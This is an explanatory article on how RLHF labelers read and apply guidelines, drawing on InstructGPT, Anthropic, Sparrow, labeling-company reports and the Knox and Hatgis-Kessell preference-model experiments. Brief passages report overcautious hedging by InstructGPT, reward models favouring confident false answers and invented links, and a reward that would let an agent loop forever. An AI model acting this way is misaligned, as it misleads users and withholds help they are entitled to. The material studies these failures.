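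For the evaluation, labelers also learned when to make an exception. They could rank an answer higher for being much more helpful if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and didn't concern a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. The main argument for long guidelines is that labelers don't have to invent their own way of settling such conflicts. But they still have to decide what counts as "slightly", and two labelers who both know the rule well can decide differently.

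### Requests from absent users

Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, and the labelers could not ask them what they meant. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to infer the user's intention as best they could and to skip a request if it was very unclear. One of the sample requests in the paper is the line "I like to play Call of Duty" repeated four times. The user might want the model to repeat the line or name a different hobby, or might only be testing how it responds.

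A labeler can understand the guidelines and still be wrong about what the user wanted. Labelers marked about 8 percent of the requests in the reward model's training data as ambiguous, but that figure covers only the ambiguities they noticed, because someone who confidently misunderstands a request has no reason to mark it. Agreement with the researchers would not show that a labeler had understood the request, since the researchers had not written it and could misunderstand it in the same way.

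Early in the project, labelers also rated whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. Abusive text, for example, could do harm in a chatbot but help someone train a filter to detect abuse. Labelers instead answered narrower questions, such as whether the text denigrated a protected class, contained violence, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. They could answer most of these from the text alone, which left less room for misreading, but a harm that fit none of the questions would go unrecorded.

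### Agreement without understanding

The screened labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time (± 1.5). A separate group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3 percent of the time (± 1.3). Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that the researchers in the 2020 summary study agreed 73 percent of the time.

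Both rates compare labelers only with each other, so neither shows that the labelers understood the task. Two people who ignored the content and independently chose the longer answer 85 percent of the time would both choose the longer answer in 72 percent of cases and the shorter one in 2 percent. They would therefore agree nearly 75 percent of the time, which falls between the two measured rates. If the better answer were equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one, they would agree with the researchers only half the time.

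The unscreened labelers' higher agreement is another reason for caution about using agreement to measure understanding, since it would imply that they understood the task better than the people the researchers had chosen for their judgment. The unscreened labelers may have relied more on obvious features such as length or fluency, while the screened labelers noticed subtler problems on which people disagree. The two groups may also have judged answers of different difficulty.

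In another check, the researchers divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for labelers in the training groups. The groups evidently judged in similar ways, but they had all worked from the same guidelines, so a misleading passage in them would probably have affected every group.

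Labelers can also cause problems by following an instruction correctly. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict this and listed factors such as the weight of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to hedge partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. If so, the labelers did what the researchers had asked, and a comprehension test would not have revealed the problem.

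A common objection to detailed guidelines is that they replace labelers' judgment with the guideline writers' views, including mistaken ones. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. They call for more research on how instructions affect labels and the resulting model, but do not compare different instructions themselves.

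### Leaving "helpful" to the workers

By contrast, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" as they saw fit. The workers chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one.

They had several reasons. They wanted to test training methods, not define good behavior. They also thought human feedback was most valuable where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down. A long definition of "helpful" might have replaced the intuitions they hoped to collect. Finally, they hoped varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much for the money as a smaller, more thoroughly checked dataset.

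However, the crowd was fairly small, and at one stage about 20 people produced roughly 80 percent of the data. Personal interpretations of "helpful" cancel out less reliably among 20 people than among thousands.

Bai and colleagues decided which workers to keep mainly by how well the workers wrote and how varied their conversations were. They had considered the usual method of comparing labels with a set of correct answers, but it did not suit open-ended conversations. When workers reviewed each other's conversations, the workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because it was harder to tell which reply was better. Dismissing workers for low agreement would therefore have removed some of the most useful ones.

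In a later check of about 320 comparisons, researchers and workers agreed about 63 percent of the time. Corrected for chance, as for the summaries above, agreement was 0.26, compared with 0.46 for the 2020 training data. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, but they suspect the sample was harder than average because their reward model also did several points worse on it.

Much of the disagreement was probably random. The largest reward model, trained only on workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more than the workers did, as one would expect if a model fitted to thousands of labels averages out individual mistakes. The reward model also chose the better answer in 86 percent of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another research group had reported an average human score of 75 percent on the same test.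 A short instruction therefore seems to have been enough for obvious cases.

It worked less well for honesty. In three of the test comparisons, the reward model gave the wrong answer a higher score with high confidence, and each time that answer was thorough but misleading while the other admitted ignorance. In the worst case, an inaccurate account of the US presidential election scored higher than a reply in which the assistant said it did not know. Workers made a similar mistake when they preferred replies with broken links, which they could have discovered by clicking on them.

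Workers did have instructions about this. They saw a pop-up window with basic rules, which linked to a longer page with examples. There they could read that the assistant often invents websites, that they should treat any link with great suspicion, and that they should never reward it for telling them something false. The researchers also advised their regular workers on Slack and discussed difficult cases with them, so Anthropic gave more guidance than its reputation suggests.

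The workers who rewarded false links may never have opened the longer page, may have forgotten it, or may have decided that checking took too long. Most of the data came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform, who were paid per task and so had a reason to hurry. The researchers wrote that they did not expect much fact-checking, although the longer page asked for it. The case illustrates the practical objection to long guidelines, that nobody can rely on labelers to read and apply them.

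### One rule at a time

DeepMind's Sparrow was an assistant that answered factual questions and could search the web for evidence. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) divided good behavior for Sparrow into 23 rules. One was a general rule against harmful statements, and the others were narrower, such as not making threats, not pretending to have a body, and staying on topic. The researchers kept each rule short enough for a labeler to understand without reading the others.

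Sparrow's labelers did two separate jobs. In one, they picked the best of several replies without going through the rules. In the other, they received a single rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and reported whether it had. One reward model learned from the rule judgments, and others from the overall preferences.

Labelers first completed five to ten practice tasks and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each. The researchers also mixed in examples with a clear right answer, and used data only from people who got at least 75 percent of them right. For the attempts to make Sparrow break a rule, they instead asked some simple questions about the instructions. Even so, labelers' agreement on the best reply was fairly low, at 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance.

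Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations to test whether narrow rules help. In about half, people tried to make the model break one particular rule. In the rest, they tried to make it say anything harmful, and their instructions listed the individual harm rules. Other labelers then judged the conversations rule by rule.

The researchers combined the answers to the narrow questions into a single verdict on whether the model had broken any harm rule. Agreement on this verdict was 0.53 (95 percent confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59), compared with 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) when labelers answered the general question about the same conversations. This is one of the few direct comparisons between vague and specific instructions for judging an assistant. Agreement measures only whether people read a rule in the same way, but a specific rule such as "do not make threats" is harder to misread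 than "do not cause harm".

The specific rules also made the labels more useful for training. The researchers compared a classifier that saw the text of each rule with one that learned only whether a conversation had broken any rule. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the first classifier scored the conversation with the violation higher 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the second. With half the training data, the figures were 81 and 69 percent.

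The experiment also provides some evidence that people overlook rules in a long list. Those given the general task could see the harm rules, but they seldom led the model to break certain ones, such as the rule against financial advice. Glaese and colleagues think this rule was less likely to come to mind. Assigning one rule at a time solved the problem because the labeler had no other rules to remember.

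However, at least 19 of 566 conversations from the general task contained harms that none of Sparrow's specific rules covered. Sparrow also often copied text word for word from its sources, which the researchers suggested further rules could reduce. OpenAI had found the same kind of gap in 2019, when its instructions for summaries did not mention copying. Labelers also judged conversations one at a time, so they could not notice patterns across many of them, such as a tendency to give stereotyped answers, which training made somewhat worse.

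### Who settles conflicts between rules

Suppose a user describes chest pain and asks what to do. Two of Sparrow's rules apply: the assistant must not offer medical advice and should suggest a doctor, and it must clearly address what the user asked. Labelers may correctly judge that a reply that only recommends a doctor follows the first rule but breaks the second. Because each labeler considers one rule at a time, they don't have to decide which rule matters more.

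For Sparrow, a formula made that decision:

reward = preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and formatting

The researchers first divided the scores by their standard deviations to put them on a common scale. If all 23 rules enter the average, a drop of one standard deviation on one rule lowers the reward by 1/23, or about 0.04. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations in how much people like the answer would more than offset this. Clear violations of a rule that the model rarely breaks can score many standard deviations below that rule's mean, so they lower the reward by more. Giving the rules equal weight is itself a judgment about which rules matter, and labelers had no part in it.

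Glaese and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers can change the weights later without collecting new labels. OpenAI could not easily do so with its rankings, since labelers had already combined helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness in each choice. Also, if labelers misread one of the separate rules, the mistake affects only their judgments about that rule, so researchers can find and replace them.

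Separate judgments take more work, however. Glaese and colleagues think people can keep only a handful of rules in mind, so they limited each labeler to five rules per conversation. Under this limit, each conversation needs at least ten labelers for two people to judge each of 23 rules. The researchers did this complete review only for their experiment.

The paper also reproduces an edited Slack conversation in which the researchers struggled to apply the rules. A user had asked for help finding a boyfriend, and one researcher thought Sparrow had wrongly assumed the user was a woman. A colleague pointed out that it had not, and the first researcher changed their mind. Another researcher then noticed that Sparrow had described itself as "clearly not a male", which might suggest that it had some other gender. They concluded that Sparrow had not broken the first rule, but another rule might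 apply, and a labeler who had received only the first rule would not have been looking for that.

Training reduced Sparrow's rule violations, and people who tried to make the trained model break a particular rule succeeded in 8 percent of conversations. Labelers following the same rules judged whether a rule was broken, so the figure has the same weakness as OpenAI's 2019 evaluation.

### How much discretion labelers have

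More recent work has tried to measure how much guidelines leave to labelers. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare labelers to judges, who must apply general laws to cases that lawmakers did not foresee. The study sorts each pair of answers into one of these cases:

- Consensus: at least one principle favors an answer and no principle favors the other. Labelers have no discretion.
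- Conflict: principles favor different answers, so labelers have to decide which principle matters more.
- Indifference: no principle favors either answer, so labelers can use any standard they like.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to two public datasets. One was the harmlessness data from Anthropic's project, and the other was a safety dataset from Peking University (PKU). OpenAI's model GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favored. Principles conflicted in 15 to 20 percent of pairs. Where they agreed, the study counted how often the labeler had nevertheless chosen the other answer:

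| Who chose | Against the consensus, Anthropic data | Against the consensus, PKU data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human labelers | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model based on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

The choices that Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary are not necessarily errors. The labelers had never seen these 21 principles, which come from a different project. A "consensus" can also rest on a single principle while the other 20 favor neither answer, and a labeler might reasonably care more about something not on the list. The result also depends heavily on the judge. GPT-4o itself scored nearly perfectly, while other capable models departed from its verdicts far more often. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that judging even a single principle can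 require discretion.

Both reward models were trained on the human labels. In the Anthropic data, people chose against the consensus 29 percent of the time and the reward models about 22 percent, so some of the human choices were probably slips that averaged out in training. Most of the departures remained after training, and they may reflect standards that many workers shared, mistakes by GPT-4o, or errors that the reward models made on their own.

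The study also counts which principle labelers favor when two conflict. In the Anthropic data, they most often sided with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and least often with helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which makes sense for data about avoiding harm. The same count would help researchers catch labelers who misread their instructions. If researchers tell labelers to put helpfulness first, as Ouyang and colleagues did for their training data, they can check which principle labelers favor in pairs where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness.

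The three cases also show why longer guidelines alone cannot solve the problem. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding a principle leaves fewer pairs that no principle covers, but probably creates more conflicts between principles. Making the principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs uncovered. Guidelines can rank the principles, as OpenAI's did, but people still have to apply the ranking. According to *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), every label requires someone to interpret the request, connect it to vague or conflicting principles, and decide which principle takes priority.

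### Guidelines at labeling companies

Companies seldom publish their current guidelines, so most of what outsiders know about labeling comes from workers and leaked messages. Google's raters, for example, work for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces Guardian reporting that includes an account from one rater, who joined in spring 2024 and had since worked on five projects, including Gemini. She sees a request and two answers, picks the answer that best fits Google's guidelines rather than her own standards, and rates it on any violations. With each new project, she may also have to unlearn parts of the last one.

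Guidelines can change suddenly. Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip requests far outside their expertise, such as a technical question about cardiology. GlobalLogic then passed on a new rule from Google forbidding this, Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports. According to Android Authority, raters were told to add a note saying they lacked the knowledge instead. Google replied that raters judge more than the content of answers. OpenAI had generally told InstructGPT's labelers to skip requests they lacked the knowledge to judge.

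A rater without medical training can still judge whether an answer about the heart is clear or follows the user's instructions. When judging accuracy, though, raters will tend to trust whatever sounds confident. The notes help only if the people who train the model treat those ratings differently. Some raters expressed concern about the change in their internal chats, so they could discuss the rule with each other, but they could not learn from each other what Google wanted.

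*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on data workers in the United States by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure, inadequate training and unpaid training time among the workers' complaints. Unpaid training probably makes misreadings more common, because workers who aren't paid to study the guidelines have a reason to skim them.

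Onboarding can be very fast at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with training data from about 30,000 professionals a week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one project that a worker with the pseudonym Katya joined. The introduction on Zoom began on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after workers signed the contract. Katya then rated real chatbot conversations on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practicing their English.

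On an earlier project, Katya joined a Slack channel with several hundred people, about ten times as many as worked on InstructGPT. Managers referred to the company behind the project only as "the client" and did not explain what the data was for. Some questions are hard to answer without knowing this, because the right tone for a language tutor may be wrong for a legal assistant. InstructGPT's labelers could at least imagine a customer assistant when they were unsure.

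The earlier project also shows how the work has changed. Katya and the others wrote requests that a user might make, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of criteria for what made it ideal. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars on such criteria, because tasks such as financial analysis have no automatic test like the one that shows whether a program runs. A mistaken criterion can affect the score of every answer that someone later grades with it, whereas a labeler who misreads the goal while comparing two answers spoils only that comparison. At Mercor, other workers reviewed the lists. Each list took several hours to write, so a three-hour task would cost $135 at the $45 an hour in the advertisement Katya had first seen.

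Companies also have to check that contractors interpret the guidelines themselves. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026), contractors who reviewed ChatGPT requests for OpenAI reportedly lost their jobs for using AI tools. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit them for AI use, according to the same article. If many contractors ask the same chatbot to apply the guidelines, their labels will repeat its misreadings and agree unusually well. An audit for AI use can catch this, but it can't catch contractors who misread the guidelines without using AI.

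## A simulated delivery task: testing and training crowd workers

Researchers who have not settled what "helpful" means cannot easily test whether a labeler understands it. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) instead used a simple driving game in which success was defined exactly, as a score in dollars. They taught the game to crowd workers on Mechanical Turk, tested them on it, and discarded the labels of everyone who seemed not to have understood.

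### Teaching the game

The labelers judged a delivery van moving on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, hitting a sheep costs $50, and either one ends the trip. Each move costs $1 in gas on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A cell may also hold a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that costs $1. If the van tries to drive into a house, it stays in place but still uses gas.

Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells, as in many real tasks. A labeler who knows every rule can therefore still misjudge a clip.

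Workers alternated between reading instructions and practicing. The researchers told them that the goal was to make as much money as possible, avoiding jargon such as "reward" and "return". Workers drove the van themselves on a series of maps, each teaching one or two rules, and finished with two trips on the map that the clips would come from. Christiano and colleagues had also asked their contractors to play each Atari game for five minutes first, but those contractors learned only what they happened to encounter.

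Each worker then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips, most of them three moves long. For each pair, the worker could choose a clip, answer "same" or answer "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers.

### The comprehension test

After the labeling, workers answered seven multiple-choice questions about the game. Four of them show what the test covered:

| Question | Answer for full credit |
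| --- | --- |
| What is the goal of this world? | To maximize profit |
| What happens when you run into a sheep? | The episode ends, and you pay a penalty |
| What happens when you run into a roadblock? | You pay a penalty |
| Can it ever make sense to hit a roadblock? | Yes, sometimes |

A correct answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point. For example, workers got half a point on the goal question if they ticked "to get to a specific location" as well as "to maximize profit". The researchers removed everyone who scored below 4.5 out of 7. They chose this threshold from a histogram of the scores, trying to balance high standards against keeping enough data.

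Workers can pass under this rule even if they have misread the goal. A worker who thought the goal was to collect as many coins as possible, but answered every other question correctly, would score 6 and pass. A stricter rule could also require a correct answer to the goal question.

Knox and colleagues also removed anyone who had ever preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it did not. Of 143 workers, 58 failed the test. Another 35 passed it but were removed for preferring such a clip, which left 50 workers and 1,812 labels.

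So 41 percent of the people who passed the test made a choice that the researchers considered plainly wrong. Some of them may have misunderstood the game, but under this rule a single random error was also enough to count against a worker. If a worker saw ten pairs with a sheep collision in only one clip, and clicked the wrong side 5 percent of the time, they would have a 40 percent chance of making at least one such mistake.

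### What filtering buys and what it loses

Filtering can reduce the share of labelers who misread the task, which collecting more labels cannot do. Suppose 30 percent of labelers have misread the task, and a comprehension test screens out two thirds of them along with a fifth of those who understood it. Of those who pass, 15 percent have misread the task. In the earlier example of the robot that should stay upright, this would raise the fitted reward gap from 0.85 to 1.72 but remove about a third of the labels.

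We don't know how close the delivery test came to this, because Knox and colleagues did not report results for the unfiltered labels. They also gave the test after the labeling, so it could remove confused workers but not help them. Testing them first would have saved the workers' time and let the researchers explain the game again to those who failed.

Removing people made each remaining label nearly three times as expensive. The researchers paid $5 a session, based on $15 an hour and the median time in a pilot. They give the total cost as $2,145, but 143 sessions at $5 come to $715. The paper does not explain the difference. Because $2,145 is 143 times $15, the researchers may have multiplied by the hourly rate instead of the session payment. Each usable label cost 39 cents by the lower total and $1.18 by the higher one, compared with less than a cent for the Atari labels of 2017.

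The people who remain may also differ from those who leave in ways other than how well they understand the task. Knox and colleagues collected no demographic information, so they could not say whom their sample represented. Who the labelers are matters little for a game with a fixed score, but more when they judge values. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful, though this doesn't show which verdict was right.

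Another drawback of the sheep rule is that it uses the labels themselves to decide whose labels to keep. The remaining workers agree that hitting a sheep is bad partly because the researchers removed everyone who had ever chosen otherwise. An agent trained on these labels therefore learns to avoid sheep partly from the researchers' judgment. In a real project, researchers could apply such a rule only to outcomes they already knew were bad.

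Knox and colleagues did publish their rules and the reason for the threshold. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often give only a partial justification, or none, for design decisions such as removing labelers who give too many unexpected answers.

### Knowing the goal but answering another question

A worker could score 7 out of 7 and still give labels that the algorithm misinterprets, because workers who know that the van should make money may still compare two short clips differently. One may choose the clip in which the van earned more, and another the clip in which it drove better. If they were asked only which clip they prefer, neither has misread the question, but an algorithm designed for one kind of answer will misinterpret the other.

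Three preference models make the difference exact. Write best(position) for the most money the van can expect to make from a position onward. If the result of every move is certain, then

partial return = sum of the rewards in the clip

regret = best(start) − [partial return + best(end)]

change in expected return = [partial return + best(end)] − best(start)

Partial return, the measure Christiano and colleagues assumed, counts only what happens in the clip. Regret measures how much worse off the van is than if it had driven perfectly, so a perfect clip has a regret of zero. Change in expected return measures how much the van's prospects improved or worsened. For each measure, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two clips into the probability that a labeler prefers one to the other, with lower regret counting as better.

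Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, each coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. The van starts six moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins. In the other, it makes three moves toward the destination and collects none. Assume that the van can collect each coin only once and that there are no other coins nearby.

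| Clip | Partial return | Best total from the end | Regret | Change in expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away, two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 9 = 41 | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 | −4 |
| Toward, no coins | −3 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 | 0 |

A labeler who judges by partial return has an 88 percent chance of choosing the coins, while one who judges by regret has a 98 percent chance of choosing the drive toward the destination. Both know that a coin is worth 1 and the destination 50.

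If the algorithm assumes that the labeler judges by regret, but the labeler judges by partial return, it will infer from the labeler's choice of the coins that driving away was the better decision. It can fit this choice only by assigning more value to the coins or less to the destination.

Judging only the clip itself, as the 2017 rule required, is close to judging by partial return. The contractors who rewarded catching up in Enduro may instead have been thinking about where the car would be next.

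### When luck matters

Regret and change in expected return give the same ranking in the delivery game, where every move has a certain result. They differ when luck plays a part. For such tasks, regret compares the best total with the average result of the action the agent chose:

regret = Σ [best(position) − average total after the chosen action]

The average assumes perfect play after that action, and the sum runs over the moves in the clip.

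Knox and colleagues give the example of a safe action that earns 0 and a gamble that wins or loses with equal odds. If the gamble wins 11 or loses 10, it earns 0.5 on average, so it is the better decision and has a regret of 0 even when it loses. The safe action has a regret of 0.5. The change in expected return is +10.5 for a win, −10.5 for a loss and −0.5 for the safe action, so this measure depends on luck as well as the quality of the decision.

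Labels based on partial return may not reveal whether the gamble is worth taking. A labeler who always chooses the clip with the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last. The ranking would be the same if the prize were 9, even though the gamble would then lose money on average. Knox and colleagues prove that, with enough error-free labels, the best behavior can always be worked out if the labels are based on regret, but not always if they are based on partial return.

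Another weakness of partial return affects tasks that end when the agent succeeds. If the van gained 1 point for every move instead of losing 1, the partial return of every three-move clip would rise by 6. The differences between clips would stay the same, so the predicted choices would too, but the van would score highest by driving around forever. Only pairs in which one clip ends earlier than the other can rule out such a reward.

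### How people choose without being told

Knox and colleagues tested whether the regret or partial return model better predicted the 1,812 labels. The regret model had an average loss of 0.57 and the partial return model 0.62, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At those losses, the regret model typically gave the labelers' actual choices a probability of about 57 percent and the partial return model about 54 percent, so neither predicted individual choices well.

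The researchers also fitted a model with a separate weight for each part of the regret formula. When they scaled the weight on partial return to 1, the weight on the best total achievable from the end of the clip was 0.94, and the weight on the best total achievable from the start was −0.53. Under regret, these two weights would be 1 and −1, and under partial return both would be 0. The labelers evidently cared about where the van ended up almost as much as what it earned on the way, but they adjusted for where it started only about half as much as regret requires.

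Both preference models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 labels or more, and the regret model did so more often than the partial return model with 18 to 90 labels. The partial return model did this well only after the researchers added a second batch of labels, which included pairs in which the clips ended at different times. They collected it because the partial return model produced worse driving than random moves when trained on the first batch alone.

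One response to these results is to change the algorithm so that it assumes labelers judge by regret. Another is to persuade labelers to judge the way the algorithm already assumes they do.

### Five experiments in changing how people choose

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments on the second approach, the last of which appear in a 2026 revision. All participants learned the true rewards first. The researchers then showed them extra numbers, trained them to follow a rule, or reworded the question, and compared their choices with those of a control group.

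The table shows how many people's labels the researchers kept and what share of those people's choices matched the target preference model. The last column shows whether the algorithm learned a better reward from the changed group's labels than from the control group's. To judge this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues split the labels into training sets of various sizes and counted how often the learned reward led to driving that closed at least 90 percent of the gap between random and perfect play.

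| What changed | Target | People, changed / control | Match, control | Match, changed | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
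| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, game with luck | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, game with luck | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

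In the largest experiment, the screen showed each clip's partial return, labeled "score", or its regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told the participants to use these numbers, but the numbers strongly affected their choices. The experiment was a test of principle rather than a usable method, because calculating the numbers requires already knowing the reward that the labels are supposed to reveal.

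**Training.** The next experiment used only information that a real project could provide. Participants learned to calculate either the "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", which ranks clips in the same way as regret when both start in the same place. The training went as follows:

1. They calculated the number for several clips and got feedback.
2. They judged six pairs without being told how.
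3. They read the rule, saw a worked example, and judged six more pairs with feedback.
4. They read how not to choose. The partial-return group, for instance, learned to ignore whether the van looked likely to earn more later.
5. They judged a final six practice pairs, again with feedback.

Everyone then judged 50 pairs without feedback. Both groups followed their rule significantly more often than the control group did, though about a quarter of their choices still did not match it. The control group had seen the "score so far" during practice, but its choices matched regret more often than partial return. Showing people a number while they learn the game may therefore not be enough to make them judge by it.

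The experiment does not isolate the effect of the training, because the two groups were also asked different questions. Trained participants were asked to choose the path with the highest "score so far" or the "biggest possible final score", while the control group was asked to choose the path they preferred. Some of the effect may come from naming the rule in every question.

The partial-return group followed its rule much better than the control group did, yet the algorithm learned a worse reward from its labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of clips. Under partial return, the algorithm needs pairs in which one clip ends early to learn whether moving is penalized, and only 72 of the 500 pairs were of this kind. When the researchers added 50 suitable pairs with computer-generated labels, the learned rewards improved.

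Conversely, an algorithm that assumed partial return learned good rewards from the people trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to an earlier proof that this mismatch can produce a reward that scores each move against the best available one. An agent that follows such a reward still drives to the destination, so a wrong assumption about the labelers does not always harm the agent.

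### Why training in regret did not carry over

In practice, researchers would have to train labelers on a task with a known reward and then ask them about a task without one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues imitated this by teaching the rules with the delivery van and then collecting labels on a different game, in which a spaceship flies to Earth past asteroids, gold and space junk.

Training in partial return carried over, with a rise from 60 to 86 percent, but training in regret did not change the choices. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the regret group had to learn a harder calculation and then a second game. On a seven-point scale, this group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. They rated their skill at the calculation at 4.6, compared with 6.0.

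The fatigue explanation is plausible but not strong, since 2.4 is still near the "very easy" end of the scale. The control group also matched regret 73 percent of the time without any training, so there was less room for improvement. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but they have not yet tested this.

A short practice test may not identify the people who will follow the rule later. In the original training experiment, the researchers found no correlation between how well people in the regret group did on the last six practice pairs and how well they did on the 50 real ones. But with ten people and six practice pairs each, they could have detected only a very strong correlation. Everyone in the partial-return group did equally well in practice, so their practice results could not be used to tell them apart.

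### A few words in the question

Rewording the question takes the least effort of the changes, because it requires no extra training. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes raised the match with partial return by about ten percentage points, roughly half as much as training did. The question about decision-making had no clear effect. (The paper's summary table marks the match with regret as slightly improved, but its detailed figures show a slight fall.)

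Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose the wording by proposing questions and voting on them. One question they rejected asked people to consider "only exactly what happened during the path", which resembles the rule from 2017. Testing that question would have shown whether the rule works.

In the last experiment, the researchers added tunnels that send the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. Entering a tunnel is a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, but it can turn out well in both cases. To encourage people to judge by the change in expected return, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They measured fit by the loss, which also takes into account how strongly a model predicts each choice. The question made the labels fit regret significantly better, but not the preference model it was meant to encourage, which suggests that even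 researchers who think carefully about a question may not foresee how labelers will read it.

Small changes of wording have similar effects elsewhere. Ghafouri and colleagues cite the classic finding that people choose differently when they read about a "90% survival rate" than a "10% mortality rate", although the facts are the same. They recommend wording equivalent items differently to see whether labelers' answers change. People may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, earlier studies found that people who believe their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgment to teach it better norms.

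Interpreting a set of labels therefore requires knowing what the labelers read. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treated RLHF as a kind of survey and examined OpenAI's alignment reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017. They concluded that companies disclose too little about RLHF for people with different values to evaluate the finished systems properly.

### How much weight the results can bear

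Four of the five experiments had nine or ten people in each group. Each person made about 50 choices, and the significance tests compare individual choices even though one person's choices are not independent of each other. If people's rates of matching regret varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between two groups of ten would have a standard error of 4.5 points. The 6.6-point gain from training in regret could then easily be due to chance, but the 21.8-point gain from training in partial return could not.

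The results for learned rewards are less certain, because the researchers judged them from graphs without a statistical test. In two comparisons, the learned reward improved even though the choices did not match the target more often. The labels might have improved on the pairs that mattered most, or the difference might be noise.

The researchers again removed many participants for failing the comprehension test, which now had six questions and a pass mark of 3.5, or for preferring a sheep collision. They removed 19 of 49 people in the first training experiment and 33 of 60 in the first question experiment. They had planned for ten people per group in the question experiment but settled for nine because, in one group, they could not find a tenth who passed before the participant pool might have changed. They lost the data from people excluded from the experiment with numbers on screen, so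 they do not know how many they removed.

In the training experiment, the researchers removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Perhaps learning to plan the best route also taught people how the game works. If so, the control group was left with only the more capable half of its recruits, while the regret group kept nearly everyone, and the training may help more than the table shows.

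The training may have changed how people choose, or it may only have taught them the rewards better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better knowledge of the rewards would have made the labels fit both preference models, whereas each group's labels fit its own target best. They accept that the training may have had both effects to some extent. The regret group's labels fit partial return somewhat better than the control group's did, as would be expected if that group had also learned more about the game.

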